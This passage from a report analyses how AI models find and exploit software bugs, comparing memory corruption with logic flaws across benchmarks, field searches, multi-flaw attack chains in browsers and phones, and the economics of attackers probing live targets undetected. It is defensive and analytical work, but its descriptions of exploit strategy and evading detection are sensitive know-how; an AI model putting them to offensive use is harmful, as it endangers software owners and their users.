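A perfect alarm would directly fix only the fourth cause of failure, in which an agent claims a success it did not have or dismisses one it did. The largest cause, not knowing the rule, is the one that Anthropic's blind and informed settings isolate. It accounts for 59.1% of failures for the strongest agent, Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.4 failed mostly by pursuing the wrong target. One model is not enough to establish a pattern, but this result is what we would expect if better models stop making clumsy mistakes before they get better at identifying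 the rule. The shares may also understate the need for an alarm, since an agent that never guesses the rule never gets far enough to misjudge a result.

### Logic flaws that pay

Models do not struggle with logic flaws in smart contracts, so being a logic flaw does not by itself make a bug hard for AI. Maaz and colleagues write that logic bugs caused almost all the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's earlier smart-contract test, and models have improved on that test very quickly.

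In the SCONE-bench test, a model tries to find a vulnerability in a contract and steal the funds in a local simulation. Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version on 12 contracts whose real exploits became public after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of any model they tested, so that data could not have included the exploits. Each model had eight attempts per contract, and they converted the largest amount it stole into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

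Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model, and was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited the contract from the Truebit project, and only Mythos Preview exploited the one from Makina. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the simulated amount stolen has doubled every 0.7 months, or about every three weeks, compared with every 1.1 months for earlier models.

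Measuring progress in dollars exaggerates its pace. Suppose that 11 of the contracts held $1 million each and the twelfth held $24 million. A model that could already exploit the first 11 would more than triple its total by learning to exploit the twelfth. A doubling time of three weeks also implies a more than 100,000-fold rise in a year, which is impossible with a fixed set of contracts, and Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract in this set. The number of contracts solved would be a steadier measure, but a coarse one, since there are only 12.

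If the 12 newer contracts resemble the earlier ones, this is rapid progress on a task made up largely of logic flaws, even with the dollar figures discounted. The balance check partly explains the progress, because an agent in the simulation can see at once whether it has more money than before. The agent also knows which rule to break because it is instructed to steal, so it starts in the informed setting. It still has to work out how the contract's arithmetic or permissions let money leave, and general skill with code helps with that.

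Smart contracts have other advantages unrelated to verification. They are usually short, their source code is often public, and people have written detailed accounts of past thefts. An experiment could separate these causes by asking models to find a different kind of flaw in the same contracts, one that freezes other people's money without paying the attacker. The code would be just as short and public, but the attacker's balance would no longer confirm success. A sharp drop in scores would point to verifiability as the cause.

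### Comparing the scores

Within any one of these tests, the scores of different models are comparable, because the bugs and the grader stay the same. Later models did better on all the tests that covered more than one generation:

| Test | What the model has to do | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Exploit a known crash | Opus 4.6: 2 of 250 | Mythos Preview: 181 of 250 |
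| ExploitGym | Exploit a known bug | Opus 4.6: 15 of 898 | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 |
| OSS-Fuzz, lowest two tiers | Find a crash | Opus 4.6: 250 to 275 of about 7,000 | Mythos Preview: 595 of about 7,000 |
| Past logic flaws, rule withheld | Find a logic flaw | Opus 4.5: 5 of 21 | Mythos 5.2: 15 of 21 |
| The nine that no model recalled | Find a logic flaw | Opus 4.5: 1 of 9 | Mythos 5.2: 5 of 9 |

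The percentages in different rows are not comparable. Mythos 5.2's 71% on logic flaws does not mean that it did better than Mythos Preview, which scored 8.5% on OSS-Fuzz, because the researchers knew that all 21 logic flaws existed, while many of the 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points may contain no flaws.

Growth rates are almost as easy to misread. Crashes found on OSS-Fuzz rose 2.3-fold in about two months, between a February model and an April one, while logic flaws found rose threefold in a year. These periods are too different to show that growth is slower on logic flaws, because the two months contain a single release that Anthropic describes as a leap, while the year contains that leap plus the smaller steps around it. A fair comparison needs the same pair of models on both kinds of test, with bugs of similar difficulty. The logic-flaw test also cannot show much more growth, because a model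 that finds 15 of the 21 flaws has only six left to find.

Changing the conditions of a test can affect a score as much as switching to a new model. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers asked AI agents to repair 112 real bugs. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on the C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, with no change to the model. AnonVul's 20-minute limit and Anthropic's allowance of three runs per bug are also test conditions that could affect scores.

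The same study comes closest to grading one set of work by both kinds of check, though it is about repairing bugs rather than finding them. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its repairs passed the project maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. About a third of the repairs that stopped the crash therefore broke a rule that only the maintainers' tests covered. A repair can block the path to the crash without fixing the flaw, or reject unusual inputs that the program should accept. Both counts used the same bugs, model and repairs, so the whole difference comes from which of the program's rules each check tested.

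These test scores don't show what caused a gain. Mythos 5.2 may find more logic flaws because skill from confirmable tasks carried over, because Anthropic trained it on logic flaws paired with their patches, or because it has read more about compression formats. The rise from 1 to 15 is evidence that skill on logic flaws has not stopped improving, at least for flaws that break publicly known rules.

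## Which kinds of bugs AI systems have found in real software

Most tests so far used bugs that researchers had chosen in advance. When AI systems search real software, they report whatever bugs they find. The largest published search of this kind counts against the argument for uneven growth, because more than nine in ten of its findings were bugs that do not crash a program. A smaller search, in which researchers already knew many of the bugs, showed the lead on memory corruption that the argument predicts.

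### NOVA's 14,090 findings

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an automated system called NOVA and ran it on the source code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months. NOVA reported 14,090 vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*. Memory and calculation errors made up 557 (4.0%). Flaws in resource management and flaws that let an attacker make a program unavailable bring the total to 1,121 (8.0%). Fuzzers have handled these classes for years, whereas the other 92% are flaws that don't stop the program from running.

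That 92% covers more than logic flaws. It includes broken access control, which a machine can confirm only if it has the program's own rules, but also code injection and path traversal, a flaw that lets an outsider reach files outside the folder a program is meant to serve. A machine can confirm many injection and traversal bugs on almost any program by using a planted secret. NOVA is therefore good evidence that AI can find bugs that don't crash a program, but weaker evidence that it can find bugs no machine can confirm.

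Unit 42 says that NOVA's own validation pipeline confirmed every finding. The evidence is strongest for supply-chain flaws, where an application is vulnerable because it relies on a faulty package that someone else wrote. Of NOVA's 5,421 supply-chain findings, 1,280 were flaws in packages and 4,141 were cases where an application's code reaches a faulty package. For 2,776 of the 4,141, NOVA launched a working proof of concept from the application itself, which shows that an attacker could trigger the flaw there. A list of the application's packages cannot show this. For an access-control finding, the pipeline would also have to decide whether the designers meant to allow what the proof of concept did.

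Outsiders can't check those decisions. Unit 42 has not named any affected project, listed any public identifiers or said when it told maintainers about the flaws, although it says it is working with them. The best independent evidence is that 85 findings match public records, most of which appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA found the same flaw. Those 85 are probably real, but they are only 0.6% of the total.

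Findings outside the fuzzer-friendly classes would still be the majority even if most of them were wrong. If half of these 12,969 findings were wrong and every finding inside those classes was right, they would still make up 85% of the valid ones. More than 91% of them would have to be wrong before the two groups were equal.

The types of bugs NOVA found varied with programming language. Findings clustered in memory safety for C and C++, and in injection, server-side request forgery and prototype pollution for JavaScript and TypeScript. Prototype pollution lets an outsider change default values that other parts of a program inherit. Broken access control dominated in PHP, Java and Python. Those three languages manage memory automatically, so memory corruption is rare in programs written only in them, and NOVA would report few memory bugs there however good it was at finding them.

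### The denominator problem

To measure how good a system is at finding a class of bugs, a researcher has to know what fraction of those bugs it found, but searches of real software almost never show how many there were.

Suppose a company's software contains 20 memory corruption bugs and 1,000 logic flaws, though nobody knows these totals. An AI system searches it and reports 166 bugs:

| | Bugs in the software | Bugs found | Share of the class found | Share of all findings |
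|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 20 | 16 | 80% | 10% |
| Logic flaws | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 90% |

Logic flaws make up nine in ten of the system's findings, but the system also misses 850 logic flaws and only four memory bugs. One type of bug can make up most of the findings simply because it is common.

Counts over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose the next model finds all 20 memory bugs and 300 logic flaws, which is a quarter more memory bugs and twice as many logic flaws as before. A chart of the counts would show much faster progress on logic flaws, even though the new model still misses 700 of them and has no memory bugs left to find.

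NOVA reported 11.6 other bugs for every one in the classes that suit fuzzers. If false findings are rare, that figure is the product of two unknown ratios:

11.6 = (N₂ / N₁) × (s₂ / s₁)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of fuzzer-friendly and other bugs in the projects, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each that NOVA found. If the other bugs are 11.6 times as common, NOVA finds both kinds equally well. If they are 50 times as common, NOVA is more than four times as likely to find a given fuzzer-friendly bug as a given bug of the other kind. If they are five times as common, NOVA is better at finding the other kind. Fuzzing has probably made N₁ smaller, since Google's OSS-Fuzz had helped fix more than 10,000 flaws in 1,000 projects by August 2023.

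Bugs that other people find later could give a rough estimate of the share of each class that NOVA finds. Its 85 matches would be most of the total if others had published 100 vulnerabilities in the same projects during the following weeks, but fewer than one in ten if they had published 1,000. Separate estimates for each class would be more useful than the full count of 14,090, though they would cover only the kinds of bug that people notice.

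Over half of NOVA's findings came from fewer than 100 projects, which averaged more than 70 each, while the remaining 3,800 or so averaged fewer than two. The mix of bug classes therefore mostly describes a small number of large programs. Totals also depend on what counts as one bug. NOVA's 4,141 exposed applications trace back to about 1,280 package flaws, so one programmer's mistake could count several times.

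### Ten network stacks

Forescout, another security company, combined Claude models with existing security tools to search for bugs in ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. It already knew part of what there was to find. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes three stages. Code scanners flagged suspicious patterns, AI agents judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit the code, and the system then tried to run the software and trigger the bug. Researchers could step in to guide the work.

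The automated process produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312 (32%). Sixty-six of the confirmed bugs were new. The other 33 were among 82 known vulnerabilities that the team used for comparison, so the system rediscovered 40% of the known bugs.

It did best on memory errors in code that processes network traffic, and worse on flaws of logic and design, such as values that are supposed to be random but are predictable. For example, a network stack that numbered its connections 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 would work normally, and no single run would look wrong, but an outsider who guessed the next number might be able to forge messages.

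The argument predicts this result, but the crash signal may not be the only cause. The team wrote 32 scanning rules from the records of earlier investigations, covering problems such as copying more data than a buffer can hold. If no rule matched a flaw, the agents were less likely to look at the code that contained it. If those investigations also supplied some of the 82 known bugs, the rules partly gave away the answers, and 40% is too high. The comparison also only ranks the two kinds of bug and does not show how fast newer models are improving on either.

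Even in a search that did best on memory errors, validating the candidates took about 80 hours, or roughly 15 minutes each, compared with about 10 hours for the automated analysis. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 in total, at most $23 per confirmed bug. Software without source code cost about six times as much to inspect because the tools first had to reconstruct the program, and mistakes in the reconstruction can cause false alarms.

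### New logic flaws in four projects

Anthropic also searched for undisclosed bugs in its December 2026 study of logic flaws, which produced the 21-bug benchmark. Help Net Security reports that agents reviewing code found one in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks software before it runs. The flaw was in the update process and could have let the chip run unverified firmware. The agents used the same method to find a flaw in macOS that could let an ordinary user take ownership of certain files and gain root access, or full control of the machine. The makers had patched both flaws by the time Anthropic published.

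Informal correctness proofs found many more bugs, including more than 100 in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs that users submit are safe to run inside the operating system's kernel. They also exposed several dozen problems in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. In one case, the compiler accepted a program in Rust's "safe" subset that used memory after freeing it. Maintainers have patched the eBPF bug that Anthropic describes and were still working on the Rust one.

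These findings are strong evidence that AI can find bugs that don't cause crashes, even in software that experts have studied closely. But all four projects, like the programs in the benchmark, have rules that a capable reader can discover. A root of trust should run only verified firmware, an ordinary user should not gain root access, the verifier should reject unsafe programs, and safe Rust should never use freed memory.

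The verifier and the compiler are meant to stop other programs from misusing memory, so testers can also confirm logic flaws in them in an unusual way. If the compiler wrongly accepts a program, a tester can run that program with AddressSanitizer and get an ordinary memory-error report. This gives the model an automatic check for a logic flaw that would not crash the compiler itself.

In one afternoon, compiler engineer Lebar (2026) spent more than $10,000 on AI agents that read the code of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. They reported hundreds of plausible bugs of a similar kind, though some may not be real. Many of the reported bugs were miscompilations, in which the compiler turns a correct program into one that does something else. SemiAnalysis explains that a tester can check for these by running the program before and after compilation and comparing the results.

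He also gives a rare field estimate of progress. Soon after his search, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and a new mode for its coding agent. In early trials, the two together cut the cost per bug of medium or high severity to about a fifth. Lebar warns that the margin of error is very large, and part of the saving came from filtering out unimportant bugs. Still, the improvement came quickly, on a class of bugs made up largely of logic flaws.

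### Five attack chains

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attack chains that an unreleased research model had built. An attack chain combines several weaknesses so that each step makes the next possible. Sorting the five by the kind of flaw they use gives a different picture from NOVA's:

| Target | Effect of the attack | Kind of flaw |
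|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A web page runs code outside the browser's sandbox | Memory corruption |
| Safari | One website reads data from others | Memory corruption |
| Windows | An outsider crashes a server | Memory corruption |
| Linux | An outsider takes full control of a server | Probably memory corruption |
| Android | Someone with a locked phone copies its photos | Probably logic flaws |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists four flaws in the Chrome chain. The first corrupted memory in the V8 engine, and the second allowed an escape from V8's sandbox. The third was a race condition, a bug that depends on the order of events, which exposed memory that the attacker should not have seen. The last was a stale pointer in a sign-in feature.

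Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) explains that, in the Safari attack, the model first gained full access to the browser's memory and then changed a value to switch off the rule that one website may not read another's data. The attack looks like a logic flaw because it breaks that rule, but it depended on access to memory. In the photo program, an overlong caption likewise overwrote the mark that kept a photo private. Mynavi News also identifies the Windows flaw as a read outside a buffer.

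The Linux case is less certain. ITHome's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战* reports that the demonstration took 53 minutes, 48 of which were spent leaking a kernel pointer, an address inside the operating system's memory. Attackers usually need such addresses to exploit memory errors, but they are much less useful for exploiting logic flaws.

Only the Android chain seems to rest on logic flaws. According to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, the model combined weaknesses in Android's open-source components with others in Google Play services and tested the attack on a Pixel 9 phone. Kumari mentions no memory error. Even if these are logic flaws, they break a nearly universal rule that a locked phone should not give a stranger its owner's photos.

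Memory corruption leads this set partly because Anthropic was demonstrating severe attacks on browsers and operating systems, which contain a great deal of C and C++ code. Google has also assigned public identifiers to 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported. Kumari notes that 13 allowed a sandbox escape and 21 could compromise the part of the browser that displays pages. These categories describe what an attacker gains. A sandbox escape can come from a stale pointer or a missing permission check, so the totals don't show how many of the 62 were logic flaws.

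It is also unclear how much the model did alone. Anthropic reports that people supplied initial prompts and little else, but The Hacker News notes that Anthropic has not broken down the human work at each step. In its release notes, Google credits an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for some of the Chrome fixes.

Another 2026 exploit suggests a limit to this skill. Calif, a security start-up, used Mythos Preview to help build an attack on macOS that worked despite Apple's new hardware defence against memory corruption. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Helps Crack Apple M5 Security Within A Week* (2026) reports that the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes. Calif's researchers say that once the model has learned to attack one class of problem, it can handle almost any problem in that class. Getting past the new defence still took considerable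 human expertise, although success was as easy to confirm as in any other exploit. This fits the explanation that models do well on what they have read about better than the explanation that the crash signal alone accounts for their success.

### Searches by the owner

The strongest field reports of AI finding bugs in business rules come from companies that searched their own code. WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) describes a pipeline that has run more than 1,000 scans since March and produced dozens of worthwhile findings. Several were severe flaws that the company's earlier tools and reviews had missed.

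One was in a WorkOS login system that emails users a one-time code. WorkOS serves many businesses, and each can legitimately request a code for a user in its own environment. The login check confirmed that a code was correct and recent but not which environment it came from. An attacker could create an account with a victim's email address, obtain a code for it and log in as the victim at another company. Each step was authorised in some setting. WorkOS fixed the flaw promptly and found no evidence that anyone had used it.

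The model did not find such flaws when the engineers asked only for security problems. They refined the instructions until models could fairly reliably find one flaw that they had already discovered. The models did better when the prompt said that the code contained at least one critical vulnerability, and when it asked them to check that each credential was tied to the right user, organisation and action. This last requirement is a general form of the rule the attacker broke, so the prompt falls between Anthropic's blind and informed settings.

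WorkOS also gives its validating agent written notes on whom each product trusts and which risks the company accepts. Engineers update these notes after disagreements. The company says the notes improved the system's judgement more than any new model did, and that most findings that reach its tracking system are now real.

Intuit, which makes financial software, reports similar results from NightFalcon, a system it built with OpenAI. OpenAI gives the example of someone raising an approved expense claim from $50 to $500 without triggering a new approval. Teams can supply their policies and permission rules, and the agents check whether the code enforces them across services. Intuit says 87% of the findings were real vulnerabilities, which it fixed. That is close to the share of real bugs among Mythos Preview's reviewed reports, but it doesn't account for vulnerabilities NightFalcon missed.

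WorkOS and Intuit could say which actions they meant to forbid, unlike the owners of the projects that NOVA read, so the two companies' results do not show how well AI would work out those rules on its own.

### Instructions, delays and sales

The bugs an AI system finds depend as much on what people tell it to look for as on which software it searches. VentureBeat describes two uses of Claude in early 2026 that targeted different kinds of bugs. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory corruption and reported more than 500 new bugs. Claude Code Security, which Anthropic released in February as a limited preview, looks for flaws in business logic and access control.

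Amazon Web Services announced in December 2026 that its bug finder, Project C2, had found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects. Developers give the service their code and a sentence or two about the kinds of bug they want it to find (iTnews, *AWS unveils new software bug finder*). AWS did not break the bugs down by class, and any breakdown would have depended on what developers asked for.

Many findings stay private for months during the disclosure process. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, 99% of the severe vulnerabilities it claimed were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By then, Carlini had used Claude Code to identify five vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, including an overflow dating from 2003. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that he was holding back hundreds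 of other crashes he had not yet validated. Forescout likewise withheld the names of three of its ten network stacks while developers investigated.

The delay may vary by type of bug. A maintainer who receives a memory-error report can run the attached file and see which line is responsible, whereas a report of a logic flaw may lead to an argument about what the program should allow. If so, public lists would show memory corruption first and logic flaws months later, even if an AI system found both on the same day. Public records can also omit the AI system's role. The Hacker News notes that the official record for the Windows flaw names no finder, and Mynavi News found that the record places the bug in a different Windows component from the one Anthropic named.

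Nearly all these figures come from companies with something to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities rested on 198 manual reviews, and that many of the bugs were in older software or impossible to exploit. Commercial interest can also skew which classes of bugs companies report. Palo Alto Networks benefits from showing that NOVA finds bugs that free fuzzers miss, and a browser attack that opens a calculator makes a better demonstration than a missing permission check. Forescout also sells security products, but it published the 49 known bugs its system failed to find, which does not help its sales.

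## What uneven growth would mean for attackers, defenders and forecasts

If AI systems improve unevenly, the effects will depend partly on who uses them, because attackers and defenders look for the same bugs but confirm them in different ways. A flaw that a defender's tools cannot confirm may be obvious to an attacker who profits from it.

### What an attacker can see

An engineer at the mug shop who finds the order for −3 mugs has to decide whether the shop should have accepted it, while the thief who placed it only has to check his card statement. If $60 has arrived, the attack worked, whatever the shop's rule about quantities.

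Attackers can run a check like this for many logic flaws. Someone who wants to read strangers' messages on a website can open two accounts, write a message in one and try to read it from the other. A Graylog user with the Reader role who obtains an administrator's token can test it by opening a page that the server refused to show him earlier. The attacker picks an effect he wants, and the designers usually meant to forbid such effects, so he needs to know much less about the program's policy than a defender does.

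*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test the model on current software and devices. Irregular planted no flaws and gave the model verifiable objectives. On an up-to-date phone, GPT-6 Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change and delete them. The model took apart the relevant system components, tried the method on its own message databases, and then used it on the target message. This looks like a logic flaw, since the app could do more than its permission allowed. The objective specified both what to look for and what counted as success.

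An attacker can't always tell whether an attack worked. A shop may hold refunds for a week, or a request may change another user's record without showing the sender any sign of it. He may also mistake public data for private data. But an attacker whose agent steals something worthless has only wasted some tokens, whereas a defender who mistakes legitimate refunds for attacks and blocks them has broken the shop.

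If verifiability drives progress, attackers' tools may lag less on logic flaws than defenders' tools do, at least where exploiting the flaw brings a visible gain.

### Searching a live target

The thief can use the card statement as a check only by attacking the real shop. Heelan separates problems an agent can solve offline from those it has to solve inside someone else's running systems. An agent can develop a browser exploit on its own machine and use it later. Breaking into a company's network, moving between its machines, staying there and copying data out all require some searching on live systems, where a wrong move can alert the defenders and end the operation.

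Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt leads to discovery with probability d, which ends the search. The chance of ever succeeding is

s / (s + (1 − s) × d).

Offline, failed attempts don't lead to discovery (d is zero), so an attacker who can afford enough attempts will almost certainly succeed. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of success. On a live target where 1% of failures lead to discovery, the same attacker has a 9% chance, however many attempts they can afford. That chance would rise to 50% if the model were ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, or if only 0.1% of failures led to discovery.

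Whether attackers can search offline depends on whether they can get a copy of the software, not on the kind of bug. Anyone can download a browser, or an open-source web application such as Graylog, and search it in private for both memory errors and logic flaws. Heelan is "almost certain" that an agent built on a model from late 2025 could produce working exploits for a huge number of routers and internet cameras in under a week, given their firmware, though this is a prediction, not a result. A shop's private ordering system may run only on the shop's own servers, so outsiders have to probe it live and risk discovery. Many of the unwritten rules that logic flaws break are in private business software, so this risk probably slows attackers more on logic flaws than on memory corruption.

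Attackers can sometimes avoid the risk by stealing the code. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, describes an espionage campaign that Google links to China. The attackers targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents, which they could use to look for new vulnerabilities. Stolen design documents would also reveal some of the rules that an agent needs to find logic flaws.

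Irregular's shorter tests suggest that stealth may be improving more slowly than bug-finding. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or getting past defences unnoticed, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The tests had only 22 challenges in total, so the results of one or two could change any of these figures substantially.

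Other tests leave stealth out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built simulated corporate networks for models to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. But these networks have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so d is zero. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, but does not claim the same for well-defended ones.

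Heelan suggests watching a job outside security, that of the engineers who keep a company's online services running. As with hacking inside a victim's network, some mistakes in this job can't be undone, such as deleting the live database. If companies start successfully selling agents that do this job using general-purpose models, the same models can probably do more of the work inside a victim's network. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' job.

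### The bugs attackers already use

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public. About 35% involved memory safety, and stale pointers were especially common in attacks on browsers and operating systems. The rest included injection, ways around logins and permissions, and logic and design flaws. Charrier and colleagues give no percentages for these, so we can't tell how many a machine could have confirmed. They write that command injection often gives attackers reliable control without a complex memory-corruption exploit, and that logic and design flaws are "harder for vendors to detect" because the software is behaving as designed.

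The mix of faults varies with the target. Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in business products, including 21 in security and networking equipment. Common faults in that equipment were missing input checks and incomplete authorisation, and incomplete authorisation was also the fault in Graylog.

Attackers therefore already get in without memory corruption. An AI system that excelled only at memory corruption would most reduce the cost of attacking phones and browsers, whose makers have forced attackers to chain several vulnerabilities together. In 2025, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since it began counting. With an AI system that good at memory corruption, groups that now have to buy memory exploits could make their own cheaply.

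These counts include only attacks that someone noticed. Google thinks it undercounts attacks on equipment at the edge of a network, because most of that equipment lacks intrusion detection software. An attack on a phone can count several times, because it may use three or more vulnerabilities. If the vulnerabilities used together in phone attacks are mostly memory errors, fewer than 35% of attacks involve memory corruption.

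The security vendor Securin claims that the bugs AI finds are a very different mix. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 vulnerabilities publicly credited to AI with 1,654 from 2026 that he calls weaponised, which here means only that someone has published an exploit. He also compared them with all 40,323 vulnerabilities in his 2026 data. His article gives two sets of percentages without reconciling them:

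| Share of each group | Credited to AI | With a public exploit | All of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, first set | 50.1% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption, second set | 57.7% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Injection, first set | 4.2% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Injection, second set | 3.8% | 24.3% | 20.1% |

In both sets, memory corruption is at least five times as common among the vulnerabilities AI found as among those with public exploits. But this probably reflects which code people had the models search. Many of the finds publicly credited to AI come from searches of C and C++ code. Most of NOVA's findings were not memory corruption, but they could not appear in Securin's count because Unit 42 has published no identifiers for them.

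Verma warns defenders against treating AI-found bugs as less urgent on the grounds that attackers have mostly used other classes of bug. Of 185 AI-found vulnerabilities, 29 (about 16%) had a public exploit, compared with 4.1% of vulnerabilities overall. Four of the 185 were on Securin's own list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, which is separate from the one kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. At the overall rate, we would expect about one, and chance would produce four or more less than 2% of the time. The difference could still come from which software the bugs are in, since several of Verma's examples are in Windows or the web server nginx, which attract exploit writers whoever finds the bug. A fairer test would compare AI-found and human-found bugs in the same programs.

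His examples do show how little time defenders have. One flaw in nginx had 37 distinct public exploits a little over a week after disclosure. Parse Server, a toolkit for running apps, had a flaw in how it checks login tokens, and a public exploit appeared within a day. So exploits can appear quickly for bugs other than memory corruption.

### What defenders know and what they have to fix

Defenders have the source code, can rebuild it with sanitizers and assertions, and can ask colleagues how the software is meant to behave, such as what the discount policy is. This knowledge reduces false alarms. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks reports a false-positive rate of about 30% when it searched its own products with several frontier models. The rate fell as the company taught the model about the environment it was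 searching.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie expect the model to be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and regional banking systems. But an attacker who knows one of those fields could use the model's reasoning on systems that Anthropic's own engineers don't know enough to examine. So owners of unusual software can't rely on its obscurity for protection, although they know its rules as well as the attacker does.

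The harder problem for defenders is that one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker. If a program has 20 serious flaws and its owners have a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one, the chance that they repair all 20 is only 12%.

Repair is already slower than discovery. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Part of this gap is due to timing, because many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a bug becomes public. Across all severities, Help Net Security reports that maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of 1,596 reports but added 97 fixes.

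Companies that repair their own code move faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Using a different Anthropic tool, they patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That suggests the shortage of people who can approve a change slows repairs more than the difficulty of writing it.

A repair also has to leave the program working. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents competed in contests in which they attacked other teams' systems and defended their own. They patched vulnerabilities in 54.3% of 46 trials, but the success rate fell to about 24% when the service also had to keep running and to about 15% when the defence had to be complete. Each contest lasted only 15 minutes, and with so few trials the margins of error are wide. Still, the drop is consistent with the Northwestern researchers' finding that many repairs that stopped a crash failed the maintainers' tests.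 Defenders therefore need application-specific checks even when repairing memory corruption.

### One shared issue in 121

Defenders' choice of model may also affect which bugs they find. Echo, the software supply-chain company, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source packages, with the same scaffold and validation process. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the models raised 121 distinct potential issues. Only one issue was flagged by all three, and 100 came from a single model. Echo's Yuval Saggie concludes that a defender who relies on one model might never see the vulnerability that an attacker finds with another.

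The experiment probably exaggerates the disagreement. Each model ran only once, and two runs of the same model can differ a lot, as Heelan's repeated runs of o3 showed. The 121 potential issues also include false alarms, and two models are unlikely to report the same false bug, so the models may agree more often on real ones. Running each model three times would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models rather than chance.

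SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* also found little overlap in the vulnerabilities that four models caught in two codebases. Only two of 53 categories of vulnerability were caught by all four. But SRLabs counted categories, not validated bugs, and one of the models examined only one of the codebases.

Much checking remains after the models finish. Echo's nine runs produced 446 findings, which its cleanup reduced to 152. The models rated 74 of these high or critical. After setting duplicates aside, Echo put 55 through automated tests with a proof of concept, and 42 passed. Some of the 42 may be the same bug found by different models, and no maintainer had confirmed any of them. Echo never tested the findings rated medium or low, including one flaw that was already publicly known.

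The models also disagreed about what counts as a bug. One finding was in a package with more than 350 million downloads a month. GLM-5.3 rated it critical, Claude Mythos rated it high, GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour, not a bug, and the automated validation rated it low. Adding more models can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the package's maintainers promised its users.

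Running all three models on all three packages cost about $355, so most defenders could afford to use several models. Reviewing the results takes more effort. When a crash reveals the bug, a defender can add a second or third model and keep only the inputs that trigger a memory error, but for logic flaws, someone has to read through each extra model's false alarms. If AI systems lag on logic flaws, defenders will gain more from combining models on memory corruption, while attackers who can see whether an attack paid off can combine them on both.

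### After the memory bugs

If AI finds memory corruption much faster than logic flaws, defenders may find most of the memory bugs in older code first. They would never find them all, since developers keep writing new code, but each further bug would take more effort to find.

The invented prices from the search calculation, $1 per candidate and $100 per report for an expert's time, give a rough idea of when defenders might shift from memory bugs to logic flaws. With 20 real bugs in 1,000 candidates, a memory bug costs $156 to find. Once defenders have fixed 90% of them, only two candidates in 1,000 are real and the cost rises to $656, close to the $700 for a logic flaw when the only check passes 10% of false candidates. Until then, on these figures, money spent on memory bugs removes more flaws.

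But defenders can also make logic flaws cheaper to find by writing down rules for what a program should allow. If these rules cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the cost of finding a logic flaw falls from $700 to about $210, not counting the work of writing the rules. Finding a memory bug costs the same once defenders have fixed only half of them. So it is worth starting on the rules well before the memory bugs run out, even if logic flaws aren't yet a major target for attackers' AI.

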